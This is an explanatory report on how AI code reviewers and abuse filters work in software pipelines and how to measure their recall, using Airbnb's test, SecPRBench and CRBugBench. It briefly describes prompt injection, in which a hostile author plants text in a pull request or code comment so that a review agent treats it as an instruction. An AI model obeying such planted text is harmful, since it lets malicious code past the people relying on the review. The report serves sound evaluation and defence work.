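# Overseeing AI systems that act as security reviewers and abuse filters in software pipelines

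## What AI reviewers and abuse filters do in a software pipeline

Most software grows through small proposed changes. A developer who wants to fix a fault or add a feature edits a copy of the code and submits the difference, with a title and description, as a pull request for others to review before it joins the main code base. For about fifty years, other programmers reviewed code changes. Companies now give part of this work to large language models, the kind of system behind chat assistants. An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a code change and reports flaws in it or gives a verdict on it. A related system, the abuse filter, blocks, flags or reroutes spam, fraudulent submissions, harmful content and requests for misuse, often before any person has seen them.

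The volume of code explains much of the shift. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average size of a change at Meta more than doubled in a year, while the share of changes reviewed within a day fell.

### The path of a change

An AI reviewer can check a change while it is still on the developer's own machine. Anthropic's *Code Review*, a service built on its Claude models, includes a command that reviews work the developer has not yet submitted.

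Opening the pull request starts the pipeline, the automated steps a change goes through before release. Servers compile the code and run the tests, and scanners search for known bad patterns. Most AI reviewers also start then, and run either once or again at every revision. GitHub, the code-hosting company, says its Copilot reviewer usually finishes in under 30 seconds. Anthropic's service uses several agents (models that can use tools, such as file search) to examine the change and the code around it. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25.

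Then people read the change. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) describes the usual cycle, in which reviewers comment, the author uploads a new version, and the round repeats until the reviewers approve or the author gives up. An approved change merges into the main code, and release often follows in stages. Meta, for example, sends new code to a small part of its systems first, then to more of them while engineers watch the logs, ready to roll back. A flaw found only after the change has passed review is an escaped vulnerability.

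Some checks along this path are gates, meaning the change must pass them to proceed. For example, a failing test usually stops a merge. Other checks are only advisory.

Software companies have moved checks earlier in the pipeline, and Facebook's experience with Infer illustrates why. Infer is a static analyser, a program that examines source code without running it. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* reports that Infer first ran every night over the whole Android code base, and its team assigned 20 to 30 of the reports to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. Almost nobody acted on them. The team then had Infer comment on each change during review, and developers fixed over 70% of what it reported, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms had stayed the same. Developers explained that during review they already had the code in mind, whereas a nightly report interrupted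 other work and might concern code they had never touched. The comparison is imperfect because Infer at review time reports mainly problems that the change introduces, while the nightly run also covered old ones, but the relevance of the reports was one of the two reasons the developers gave. Earlier checks also reduce costs because, as Paul and colleagues note, a vulnerability costs more to fix the longer it survives.

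### What human review delivered

Code review became a formal discipline in 1976, when Michael Fagan of IBM set out a procedure for groups to inspect code line by line, with preparation, a meeting and follow-up. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) puts the effort this took at up to three percent of a project's total. Inspection could be very thorough, and *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) cites an early case in which it found 82% of all the known defects in a released product. But meetings were slow to arrange, and practice drifted towards what researchers call modern code review, in which a few colleagues write comments in an online tool when they have time.

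Programmers often use this lighter kind of review to find defects, but most of their comments concern other things. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) reported that 44% of 873 programmers at Microsoft ranked finding defects as their first reason for reviewing. They also sorted 570 review comments by subject. Improvements to readability, style and tidiness made up 29%. Defects made up 14%, mostly small logic errors, and only five comments concerned security. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), gives similar figures for Microsoft: about 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect, and at least half concerned maintainability, the ease with which later programmers can understand and change the code. Studies outside Microsoft found a similar pattern. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered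 in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius found that three quarters of the defects reviewers identified in industrial and student projects did not affect the software's visible behavior. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* reports a similar ratio for over 1,400 changes in two open-source systems.

If few comments concern defects, reviewers may be missing defects, or most changes may contain few. These shares alone don't show which. Bacchelli and Bird favour the first explanation based on their interviews, in which developers said that colleagues picked at formatting because it was easy, and that the hard part of any review was understanding the change.

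Paul and colleagues have more direct evidence on security. They compared 516 reviews in which someone caught a security defect with 374 in which reviewers missed one, all from the history of Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. They selected the reviews by outcome, so the two numbers do not give a catch rate. Reviewers tended to catch flaws visible in a few lines, such as a wrongly calculated buffer size. They tended to miss flaws that could be found only by looking at more of the code or running it, such as weak input validation or faulty management of logins. The odds of catching a defect were lower when a change touched more directories and, oddly, when a developer had done more reviews.

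*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) found that developers know about security but do not focus on it while reviewing, and that they name lack of security knowledge as their main difficulty. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites work in which 64.7% of pull requests received no comments and another 18% received little more than "looks good to me". Some of those reviewers must have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong. Czerwonka and colleagues report that Microsoft's developers each spent about six hours a week on code review, and that the median change waited a day for its sign-offs.

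So the human baseline for security is modest. Monperrus concludes that agents should replace mandatory human review for all but high-risk, novel or regulated changes. His paper presents no new data. Its argument depends on the weakness of human reviewers and also on AI reviewers catching what people miss, which has to be measured.

### How an AI reviewer differs from a scanner

Automated code review existed long before language models. Rule-based scanners check code against rules written in advance, such as rules that flag unsafe functions or strings that look like passwords. The simplest scanners examine one spot at a time, but better ones could already analyze code across files. One of these, Infer, traced a fault in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, through 61 steps and several layers of procedure calls.

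A scanner has no information about what the code is for. *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests* (2017) describes a small comparison in which three developers informally reviewed one project and found every type of defect that the tools had found, plus 17 more. The tools could not detect logic errors, where the program runs normally but returns the wrong answer. The tools did better on tedious work, finding seven unused variables while the developers found one.

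An AI reviewer can do some of what those developers did. It can compare a change with its stated purpose, follow the effects into other files and detect a missing permission check. Adams and colleagues explain that Meta's AI reviewer can recognise a huge but trivial clean-up as harmless, even though simple checks on size and file location would flag it, and can catch a logic error that fits no pattern.

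The same flexibility brings weaknesses that scanners mostly avoid, including inconsistency. A scanner with fixed rules gives the same answer every time it examines the same code, but a language model usually generates text partly at random, so it may report a flaw in one review and miss it in the next. Monperrus lists determinism among the advantages of agent review, which is hard to reconcile with this randomness.

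The other weakness is that an AI reviewer reads what the author wrote about the code as well as the code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of review agents on changes with known bugs, each supplied with the author's title and description. In some cases the agents relied on a misleading description or code comment. An honest mistake can cause this, and a hostile author can go further with prompt injection, which is text placed in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction.

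### Accidents, attacks and abuse

Every such system can make two kinds of error. It can let a real vulnerability or an abusive item through without a warning, which is a missed flaw (or false negative), or it can warn about something harmless, which is a false alarm (or false positive). How much harm each error does depends on the system's job.

Finding accidental vulnerabilities is the most familiar job and the least adversarial, because the code's author wants the flaw found. A missed flaw may stay in the code for years, and it does damage only if an attacker discovers it or it exposes something by accident. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a developer's time. Frequent false alarms do more harm, because developers who see too many stop reading the warnings. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* stresses this danger.

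Detecting deliberately malicious code is a different task, because the author is trying to get past the reviewer. A miss can do harm at once, since pipelines hold passwords and access keys, and hostile code running inside one can copy them within minutes. In November 2026 attackers used thousands of stolen accounts to plant a program that stole such secrets and ran in at least 1,806 repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026). The harm can also spread to other software that builds on the infected code. *From single pull requests to full software packages*, by Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, points to recent incidents with packages such as axios and LiteLLM. False alarms also do more harm in this task, because each one casts suspicion on a colleague or a volunteer and calls for an investigation. The monitoring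 company Datadog handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, according to *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues. If a detector wrongly flagged one in a hundred, Datadog's security staff would have to clear about a hundred innocent changes every week.

An abuse filter often judges something other than code, such as a junk bug report or a request for an AI service's help with a break-in. Missing the report wastes a maintainer's afternoon. Missing the request is worse, because the service then assists a crime. A false alarm harms an outsider. If the filter sends a researcher's genuine vulnerability report to a spam folder, the researcher may never learn why nobody answered, and the team that runs the filter may not discover the mistake.

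### Advising, blocking and approving

The cost of an error also depends on what the system's verdict can do. Many AI reviewers only advise. Copilot by default leaves comments that do not count towards the approvals a repository requires. Anthropic's service grades its findings by severity and always ends with a neutral result, so that it never holds up a merge by itself. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* calls approval "still a human call". (It adds that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, which is a measure of how much feedback authors get and leaves open how many flaws anyone caught.)

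Anthropic publishes the number of serious findings from each review in a machine-readable form, so a team can turn an advisory review into a gate by blocking merges while that number is above zero. A review that crashes or times out also ends with a neutral result and posts no findings, so the gate has to distinguish a clean review from an unfinished one. Blocking makes false alarms more disruptive, because each one stops somebody's work until a person overrides it.

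Missed flaws matter more when an AI reviewer can approve changes. If it only advises, a human reviewer may still catch what it overlooks, provided that person reads as carefully as before. If it can approve, there may be no other reader. In *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), GitHub announced on September 1 that Copilot's approval can count towards the required number of approvals. The setting is off by default, administrators can limit it to chosen files, and any new revision cancels the approval. Meta already works this way on a large scale. Its RADAR system, which selects changes that look low-risk, had merged more than 331,000 of them by the time Adams and colleagues wrote.

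### Counting the errors

Suppose that an AI reviewer examines 1,000 pull requests, of which 20 contain a real flaw. The counts here are invented.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flaw | 16 | 4 (missed flaws) | 20 |
| Harmless | 48 (false alarms) | 932 | 980 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real flaws that the system reports, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of its reports that are real flaws, here 16 of 64, or 25%. The base rate is how common real flaws are among everything the system examines, here 2%. Accuracy is a poor guide when the base rate is this low. The reviewer in the table gives the right verdict on 94.8% of the changes, but a reviewer that never reported a flaw would be right on 98%.

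Precision also depends on the base rate. If only two changes in 1,000 were bad, as might happen with malicious code, and the reviewer still performed just as well on both good and bad changes, about 3% of its warnings would be correct.

Filling in such a table requires ground truth, a set of cases with known answers for scoring the reviewer. Working pipelines do not supply such a set, because nobody knows how many flaws remain undiscovered. Facebook's engineers therefore counted the misses later revealed by crashes or outside reports, and measured the share of warnings that led someone to act. They made no claims about their rate of missed flaws.

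Yang and colleagues instead built their ground truth from project histories. They took bugs that people had caught in review or fixed after the merge, and traced each one back to the change that introduced it. The best agent identified 71.9% of the bugs from open-source projects in its first five comments. This figure measures recall on the bugs people happened to find, not precision, because a comment that matches no recorded bug may be a false alarm or a real bug that no one had recorded. The same agent found 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those they had missed, so the choice of test cases alone changed its recall by about 15 percentage points.

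## Testing a reviewer on vulnerabilities the organisation already knows

A team that wants to measure its reviewer's recall needs code with known flaws. It can plant the flaws, take them from public records, or reuse vulnerabilities it has found and fixed in its own software.

### Planted flaws and public records

A team that plants flaws knows exactly where they are, and it can plant them in code that no model has seen. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a test on an unpublished sample device driver that the company uses in job interviews for security researchers. Microsoft's scanning system, which runs more than 100 agents on several models, found all 21 planted flaws and raised no false alarms. But somebody chose those flaws for candidates to find, and some of the accidental flaws in real code are much harder to see.

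Published collections of planted flaws are less useful. According to *OpenAnt* (2026), well-known suites such as Juliet and the OWASP Benchmark are probably in current models' training data, and they contain artefacts that let a model guess the type of flaw without analysing the code.

Public records, mainly the CVE catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, contain many real flaws. A record usually identifies the fix, and the person building a test has to work out which code was vulnerable. A common shortcut is to label every function the fix changed as vulnerable, but developers often change harmless functions at the same time to keep the code consistent. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) found that in datasets without manual checks, only 25% to 60% of the functions labelled vulnerable actually were. *VulValidate* (2026) cites an audit of 100 functions labelled vulnerable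 from each of three datasets, in which 39, 47 and 65 were actually vulnerable. A test that relies on such labels penalises a reviewer for correctly passing the mislabelled functions.

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a more careful benchmark, SecPRBench, from 265 changes to nine projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. They traced each flaw back to the change that introduced it. For most cases, they then took an input that triggers the flaw, ran it on the code before the change, with the change, and after the repair, and required the failure to appear only in the version with the change. Automatic checks settled 217 cases and people decided the other 48. The eight models tested found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws.

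A sound public benchmark may still test for the wrong flaws. SecPRBench covers C, C++ and Rust, where many vulnerabilities are memory errors. A company that runs web services may worry more about a missing permission check in an internal framework, and no public record contains that flaw. Some headline scores also measure a task other than finding flaws. Microsoft's system scored 88.45% on CyberGym, a public set of 1,507 vulnerabilities, where it received a description of each flaw and had to reproduce it.

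### Whether the model has seen the answers

Public cases may also inflate a model's recall, because the model may have memorised their known vulnerabilities in training. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark of public Python projects, warns of this risk. One way to check is to compare the model's results on flaws published before its training cutoff with its results on those published after it, as *JavaVulBench* (2026) does.

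The evidence so far suggests that prior exposure has a modest effect, or none. In SecPRBench, Yang and colleagues could make the comparison for five models. Four scored between 6.5 and 9.7 points lower on flaws fixed after the cutoff and one scored 2.6 points higher, but all five differences were small enough to be due to chance. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) added vulnerabilities collected after the training date and found no significant difference in how often models reasoned wrongly. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) found no measurable advantage from exposure on Linux kernel code. A plausible reason, according to the paper, is that 84% of the samples a model had nominally seen contained nothing useful to remember, often because the vulnerable function itself was absent from the earlier data.

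So memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the scores on public benchmarks. But these samples are too small to rule out a drop of seven points, which would matter to someone choosing a reviewer. Testing on an organisation's private code largely avoids the problem, provided no model supplier has trained on that code.

### How Airbnb built its test

Microsoft also tested its system on old versions of two Windows components. The system found 96% of the 28 confirmed vulnerabilities in the first and all seven in the second. Microsoft's engineers had written a plugin that helps the system prove its findings in the first component, so its score on that component partly reflects this preparation. Microsoft cautions that the figures do not predict what share of future bugs the system will find.

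Airbnb has published a much fuller account of such a test, *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026). The cases came from the company's security tickets. Some tickets began as reports to its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for vulnerabilities they find. Others came from penetration tests, in which a hired firm attacks the company's systems, and the rest came from Airbnb's own engineers. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri dropped tickets that had no pull request with a fix and tickets whose fix lay outside the application code. Permission flaws were heavily over-represented in the remaining tickets, so the researchers sampled them separately from other flaws. They acknowledge that the mix was partly a matter of judgement.

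If a ticket describes a real flaw in the code, the flaw must be present just before the fix merges and absent just after. For each ticket, a language model given the description checked both versions for the flaw. The test kept only the 49 cases where the model judged the flaw clearly present before the fix and clearly absent after it. In each case, the reviewer had to search the repository as it stood just before the fix.

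This check is weaker than the one in SecPRBench, because a model reads the code without running it. It may also make the test easier, because it excludes flaws too obscure for a model to recognise even with the ticket.

Testing a reviewer on pull requests takes more work, because a ticket seldom records which change introduced the flaw. Airbnb had a model study the code that the fix removed, search the history for the pull request that had added it, and rank the candidates. One author then checked the choice by hand. Airbnb excluded flaws that were older than the recorded history, came from outside software, or were hard to trace because the code had since been rewritten. It also excluded flaws that took several changes to create, such as when one pull request adds vulnerable code behind a switch and another turns the switch on. The remaining 40 cases therefore include no flaws that build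 up gradually.

The reviewer received neither the ticket nor any indication of whether the code contained a flaw. It could read files, list directories and search file names for up to 60 turns. On pull requests it used the same prompt as Airbnb's live review system, so the test measured the product the company runs. The repository searches used another prompt, which called for a full audit and included worked examples of flaws common at Airbnb. They also started from a list of modified files. If the fix later changed those same files, the list showed the reviewer roughly where the flaw was.

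Finally, a second model, GPT-5.5, was given the reviewer's findings and the ticket, and judged whether a developer who acted on the findings would have substantially reduced the problem. It could answer yes, no or unknown, and only a yes counted as a discovery.

### The results

The table gives the baseline results, before any attempt to improve the prompts.

| Model | Found in 40 pull requests | 95% interval | Found in 49 repositories | 95% interval |
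|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21 (52.5%) | 37.5% to 67.1% | 30 (61.2%) | 47.2% to 73.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13 (32.5%) | 20.1% to 48.0% | 35 (71.4%) | 57.6% to 82.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 7 (17.5%) | 8.7% to 32.0% | 18 (36.7%) | 24.7% to 50.7% |

Newer models have since appeared, so this table is not a sound basis for choosing a supplier. In SecPRBench, GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. A team therefore has to repeat its test when the model changes. The Airbnb study remains useful for its method and its findings about the misses.

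All three models did better on repositories than on pull requests. Searching a whole repository isn't necessarily easier, since the two tasks used different prompts and partly different cases. But the gap shows that Opus 4.7, which found 7 of 40 flaws in one setting, was capable of more than that score suggests.

### Why the reviewers missed flaws

Airbnb recorded each file the model opened and each step it took in every run. In 68% of its misses on pull requests, Opus 4.7 made fewer than five tool calls. In 12 of the 40 cases, it read only the diff, opened no files and returned an empty report. These were mostly small changes, such as a new setting or a one-line edit to a parameter. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri observe that permission flaws often enter through such changes. When the repository prompt called for a systematic audit, the share of misses with fewer than five tool calls fell to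 7% or less for every model.

More reading did not guarantee a better review. Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 25 tool calls per pull request, compared with 11 for GPT-5.5, but found fewer flaws. In some of the cases that only GPT-5.5 caught, Sonnet found the suspicious code but stopped investigating when it found a nearby safeguard, such as a permission check on a neighbouring function, without confirming that the safeguard covered the path in question. In other cases, it described the problem as a matter of style. Both models examined one piece of code that let a caller bypass a permission check. Sonnet called the approach unconventional, while GPT-5.5 identified that anyone could use it to perform a privileged operation on another user's behalf.

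The prompt probably suppressed some findings too. For pull requests, Airbnb told the models to report only flaws that the change introduced, to leave out anything below 70% confidence, and to miss a theoretical problem rather than create noise. When they missed the flaw in a pull request, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 reported no findings 74% of the time, and Opus 4.7 90% of the time. Such a prompt makes sense in a live system, where frequent false alarms do harm, but it means that a low score can reflect the instructions as much as the model's ability.

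Airbnb didn't test this explanation by changing only the prompt, but SecPRBench offers some indirect support. For most of its models, Yang and colleagues used a prompt that asked for every plausible failure, with any uncertainty stated. With that prompt, the model opened the right file and reported nothing in only about a fifth of the misses. In 68% of misses, it reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw, but described the wrong problem. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models and code were different from Airbnb's. In practice, a reviewer that reports nothing may need a different prompt, while one that misdiagnoses the flaw needs better reasoning or more information about the code.

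In the repository searches, Sonnet 4.6 always reported something. When it missed the known vulnerability, it reported five findings on average, many of which may have been real flaws that were not in the ticket. GPT-5.5 three times read a file containing a well-known unsafe way to load data and reported nothing.

All three models missed errors in business rules and ways to exhaust a system's resources, and did not connect an outside library's version number with its published vulnerabilities. They also failed to follow user input through many layers of services, or to recognise that a particular field held data meant only for internal use. A better prompt would not be enough to fix some of these failures. For example, the code does not show that a field is confidential if the company records that somewhere else.

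### What 40 cases can establish

A score of 21 out of 40 estimates the reviewer's recall on flaws like these, and another 40 flaws would give a somewhat different score. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the test were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way should contain the true recall.

The textbook 95% confidence interval is the observed share plus or minus about two standard errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) used simulated data to show that this method works badly for small tests. With 100 cases, the intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The method fails completely when a model gets everything right, because the estimated error is then zero and the interval shrinks to a point. For Microsoft's seven out of seven, it would imply a recall of exactly 100%.

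They recommend the Wilson interval as one of the better methods. It includes every true recall that would make the observed score unsurprising. If *p* is the share of flaws found, *n* the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the interval are

(*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± (*z*/(2*n*)) × √(4*np*(1 − *p*) + *z*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For GPT-5.5 on pull requests, *p* is 0.525 and *n* is 40. The first part, *p* + *z*²/(2*n*), is 0.525 + 0.048 = 0.573. Under the square root, 4 × 40 × 0.525 × 0.475 gives 39.9, and adding 3.84 gives 43.74, whose root is 6.61. Multiplying that by 1.96/80, or 0.0245, gives 0.162. The divisor is 1 + 3.84/40 = 1.096. The ends of the interval are therefore (0.573 − 0.162)/1.096 = 0.375 and (0.573 + 0.162)/1.096 = 0.671.

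So the reviewer's recall could plausibly be from 37.5% to 67.1%. For Microsoft's result of seven out of seven, the same formula gives a range of 65% to 100%.

Airbnb tried to improve the prompt by having a model read the traces and tickets of the missed cases and propose changes to the instructions. With the new prompt, GPT-5.5 found 23 of the 40 flaws, which raised its recall from 52.5% to 57.5%. The new score is well inside the interval around the old one. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri calculated a p-value of 0.65, which means that if the prompt made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 65% of the time, and they do not claim an improvement. Even a much larger gain would have been doubtful, because the new prompt was tested on the cases that had shaped it.

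Both prompts ran on the same 40 cases, so a paired test is better suited to the question. It ignores the cases where the prompts agree and checks whether the rest favour one prompt more than chance would. The most favourable way for the new prompt to get from 21 to 23 is to catch two flaws the old one missed and miss none the old one caught. If chance decided those two cases, both would favour the same prompt half the time, so the p-value is 0.5. To get below the usual threshold of 0.05, the new prompt would have to catch at least six flaws the old one missed, without missing any the old one caught.

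The same caution applies to the ranking of models. Airbnb made seven comparisons, and with that many, one may look significant by chance. After a correction for this, only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 on pull requests remained statistically significant. Sonnet 4.6's lead on repositories could easily be due to chance.

Adding cases narrows the confidence interval slowly. A team whose reviewer finds about half the flaws would need roughly 380 cases to narrow it to five points either side, and few companies have that many well-documented vulnerabilities. With 40 cases, a team can still learn that a reviewer misses most of the important flaws, or detect a large change such as the one between two generations of models, but the results are too imprecise to guide small adjustments to a prompt.

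### Checking the model that keeps score

These intervals don't account for errors by the judge. Airbnb did not check the judge's verdicts against human judgements at any scale. The judge, GPT-5.5, was also one of the models under test, so it may have favoured findings written in its own style. It also returned "unknown" for seven of Sonnet 4.6's pull requests and for only one of GPT-5.5's. If all seven were discoveries, Sonnet would have scored 20 out of 40 instead of 13, almost level with GPT-5.5.

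Other studies suggest that a model can do this job well when given a carefully designed task. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two doctoral students in security labelled 50 findings without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the judge agreed with them on 48. In the other two cases, it wrongly rejected a match. The judge in SecPRBench first writes down three to six conditions that distinguish the flaw from similar ones nearby. It then checks whether a finding meets them and whether the flaw is present in the code under review. When Yang and colleagues compared two models in this role, the models agreed on 96.9% of 2,143 reports.

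Strict criteria for crediting a discovery make a large difference. Yang and colleagues also ran the reviewers on code in which the original flaw had been fixed. A judge that gave credit for any warning in the right file would have recorded a discovery in 74.9% of those reviews. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports that judges of code are sensitive to the choice of model and prompt design, so a team that changes its judge can't compare new scores with old ones.

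Even when the judge agrees closely with people, its raw scores are not safe to analyse uncorrected. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found in simulations that statistical tests on raw judge scores too often show differences that do not exist. For yes-or-no verdicts, good agreement reduces this risk but does not remove it. The remedy is to have people label a sample of the cases, measure the judge's error on that sample, and correct the overall score. For example, suppose the judge credits a reviewer with finding 60% of 200 flaws. People check 40 of those cases and count 20 discoveries, while the judge counted 24. The judge's rate is ten percentage points too high on the sample, so the corrected recall is 50%, with a wider interval because the correction is itself an estimate.

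For a test the size of Airbnb's, a simpler option is to have a security engineer read every verdict. Three models each reviewing 40 pull requests produce 120 verdicts.

### Flaws outside the test

Airbnb's results come from one company, with its own languages, frameworks and coding habits. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri present the ranking of models as an observation about that code. The procedure should transfer to other companies better than the numbers do, although it needs tickets that link each vulnerability to its fix, which not every company keeps. Yang and colleagues, whose CRBugBench test the previous section described, likewise advise teams to build a benchmark from their own repositories.

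The study also measures only recall, so a reviewer that flagged everything would score very well. In SecPRBench, a security tool from Anthropic found six flaws that no model had found in a plain review, but each of the six reports contained at least 14 findings. To measure precision, someone has to check which of the extra findings are real.

The hardest limit to overcome is that the test includes only flaws somebody has found. Bounty hunters look for flaws that pay, and penetration testers look for what they can reach in the time they have. If they all overlook some kind of flaw, the test will contain no examples of it, and a reviewer that misses it will not score any lower. As a partial remedy, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri suggest that security engineers write deliberately vulnerable pull requests against the company's real code and never merge them. This would bring planted flaws back into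 the test, in code that resembles what the reviewer normally sees, and let the team choose kinds of flaw not yet recorded in any ticket.

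## How often AI reviewers miss flaws and how much their verdicts vary

Airbnb's 40 cases were too few to show which kinds of flaw a reviewer tends to miss. CRBugBench, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, has 1,800 cases, enough to show what makes a bug hard for an AI reviewer to catch. It covers bugs in general, even confusing menus, and only some of its cases are security flaws.

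### Tracing bugs to the change that introduced them

The open-source part of CRBugBench contains 1,000 tasks from 98 projects. In half of the tasks, a human reviewer caught the bug before the merge. Yang and colleagues sampled from 1.4 million review threads and kept the comments that pointed to a bug and led the author to change the code.

In the other half of the cases, the bug passed review and somebody fixed it later, so the researchers worked backwards from the fix. For each line that the fix changed or deleted, they looked up which earlier change had last touched it, then blamed the pull request responsible for most of those lines. This method can blame the wrong change, because the last programmer to touch a line may only have tidied it. A language model therefore checked whether each blamed change had introduced the bug, and rejected 432 of 1,168. The researchers then read 40 finished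 cases from both halves, and 37 contained a real bug that a reviewer could have found with the information available. A perfect reviewer would probably score somewhat below 100% as a result.

Each agent received the code before the change, the change, and the author's title and description. It was not told that there was a bug to find. It ranked its findings by severity, and three models voted on whether any of the first five described the known bug.

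The agent from the first section that found 71.9% of the bugs was Claude Opus 5. It found 79.6% of the bugs that people caught before the merge and 64.2% of those they missed. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7% overall. A review by Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost $2.97. Its recall was still only about 77% over its first ten comments, so the limit of five comments explains few of its misses.

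The remaining 800 tasks come from two repositories at one large company. Each has more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 for the average open-source project in the test. The agents' recall dropped by up to 25.5% on this code, though the paper does not specify whether this means percentage points or a share of the original score. Only 22.8% of the company's bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% of the open-source bugs, but this difference explained just a fifth of the drop. The agents may also have lacked knowledge of the company's business and internal systems. A company that buys a reviewer based on its public score should expect a lower score on its own code.

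### Which bugs the agents miss

Yang and colleagues separated the causes of a miss with a statistical model that compares cases alike in every measured respect but one. They report each difference as an odds ratio. The odds of catching a bug are the chance of catching it divided by the chance of missing it, so a 50% chance means odds of 1. An odds ratio of 0.591 lowers those odds to 0.591, which is a 37% chance. The last column of the table shows the resulting chance for a bug that the agent would otherwise have caught half the time.

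| What is different | Odds ratio | Chance of a catch, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The change is larger (by one standard deviation) | 0.591 | 37% |
| The change mixes more kinds of content, such as code, tests and settings | 0.795 | 44% |
| The change fixes a bug, rather than adding a feature | 0.521 | 34% |
| The bug affects ease of use, rather than function | 0.454 | 31% |
| The bug is severe | 1.906 | 66% |
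| The bug is visible in the changed lines | 2.621 | 72% |

The result for bug fixes is the least obvious. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent pays more attention to whether the fix works than to what else the fix breaks. Security patches are bug fixes too, so an AI reviewer may be weakest on changes meant to fix vulnerabilities. The programming language and the size of the repository had no significant effect. These are all associations, and some unmeasured feature of the changes could explain them.

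When agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. Across six leading models, 95.6% of runs opened that file, 80.2% reported some problem in it, and 56.2% reported the right one. The agents mostly read and searched. Only 8% of their steps ran code, though doing so sometimes exposed the bug. In one review, Opus 5 collected about 25 archived web pages, ran the changed program on them, and found that it failed on most of the pages it was supposed to handle. But in another, it assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

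### What people and agents catch together

Paul and colleagues found that human reviewers have some of the same difficulties with sprawling changes and hidden flaws. If human and AI reviewers miss the same flaws, using both helps less than one would expect from their separate scores.

CRBugBench makes it possible to measure the overlap. The counts below are calculated from Opus 5's recall on each half of the open-source tasks.

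| | Agent caught | Agent missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People caught before the merge | 398 | 102 | 500 |
| People missed | 321 | 179 | 500 |
| Total | 719 | 281 | 1,000 |

Of 1,000 bugs, people caught 500 and the agent caught 321 of the rest, for a combined coverage of 82.1%. The agent missed 28.1% of the bugs overall, but it missed 36% of those that people had missed and only 20% of those they had caught. If its misses had been independent of people's, about 140 bugs would have got past both instead of 179, and combined coverage would have been 86%.

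So the agent's misses are only moderately correlated with people's, and it still caught most of the flaws that people had missed. People did better on maintainability problems, with odds 2.7 times the agents', while the agents did better on severe bugs and reliability.

The 82.1% figure is not a forecast for any particular team, because the researchers chose 500 bugs that people had caught and 500 that people had missed. If a team's reviewers caught only 30% of its bugs, and the agent's recall on each kind stayed the same, the combined figure would be about 75%. The calculation also assumes that people read just as carefully after an AI reviewer has checked the change.

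### Evidence on security flaws

A commercial AI reviewer performed very poorly in an early security test. For *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) submitted code from seven collections, with hundreds of documented vulnerabilities, to a public preview of Copilot's review feature. Copilot made fewer than 20 comments, mostly about spelling and minor style issues. On WebGoat, a training application full of standard web flaws, it reviewed 1,011 files and pointed out one typing error. Some of the pull requests in the study contained an entire application, which is far from normal use. The study tested a preview from February 2025, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

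Sashiko is an open-source AI reviewer that reads every change sent to the Linux kernel's main mailing list. Its lead developer at Google, Gushchin (2026), reported in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* that it had found 53% of 1,000 recent bugs, up from a little over 30% a couple of months earlier. Sashiko's documentation gives 53.6%. Like CRBugBench, this test covers bugs in general.

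Human reviewers had missed all 1,000 kernel bugs, so the fair comparison is with the CRBugBench bugs that people also missed. Opus 5 found 64.2% of those CRBugBench bugs, and most of the other models found between 45% and 49%. The two tests used different code and scoring, but an AI reviewer from the first half of 2026 seems to have caught around half of the bugs that people missed. Gushchin adds that some of the kernel bugs, such as tricky build failures, are very hard or impossible to spot by reading the code. He gives no false-alarm rate, which he calls much harder to measure. After reading a number of reviews himself, he judged that Sashiko was rarely completely wrong but sometimes raised trivial points.

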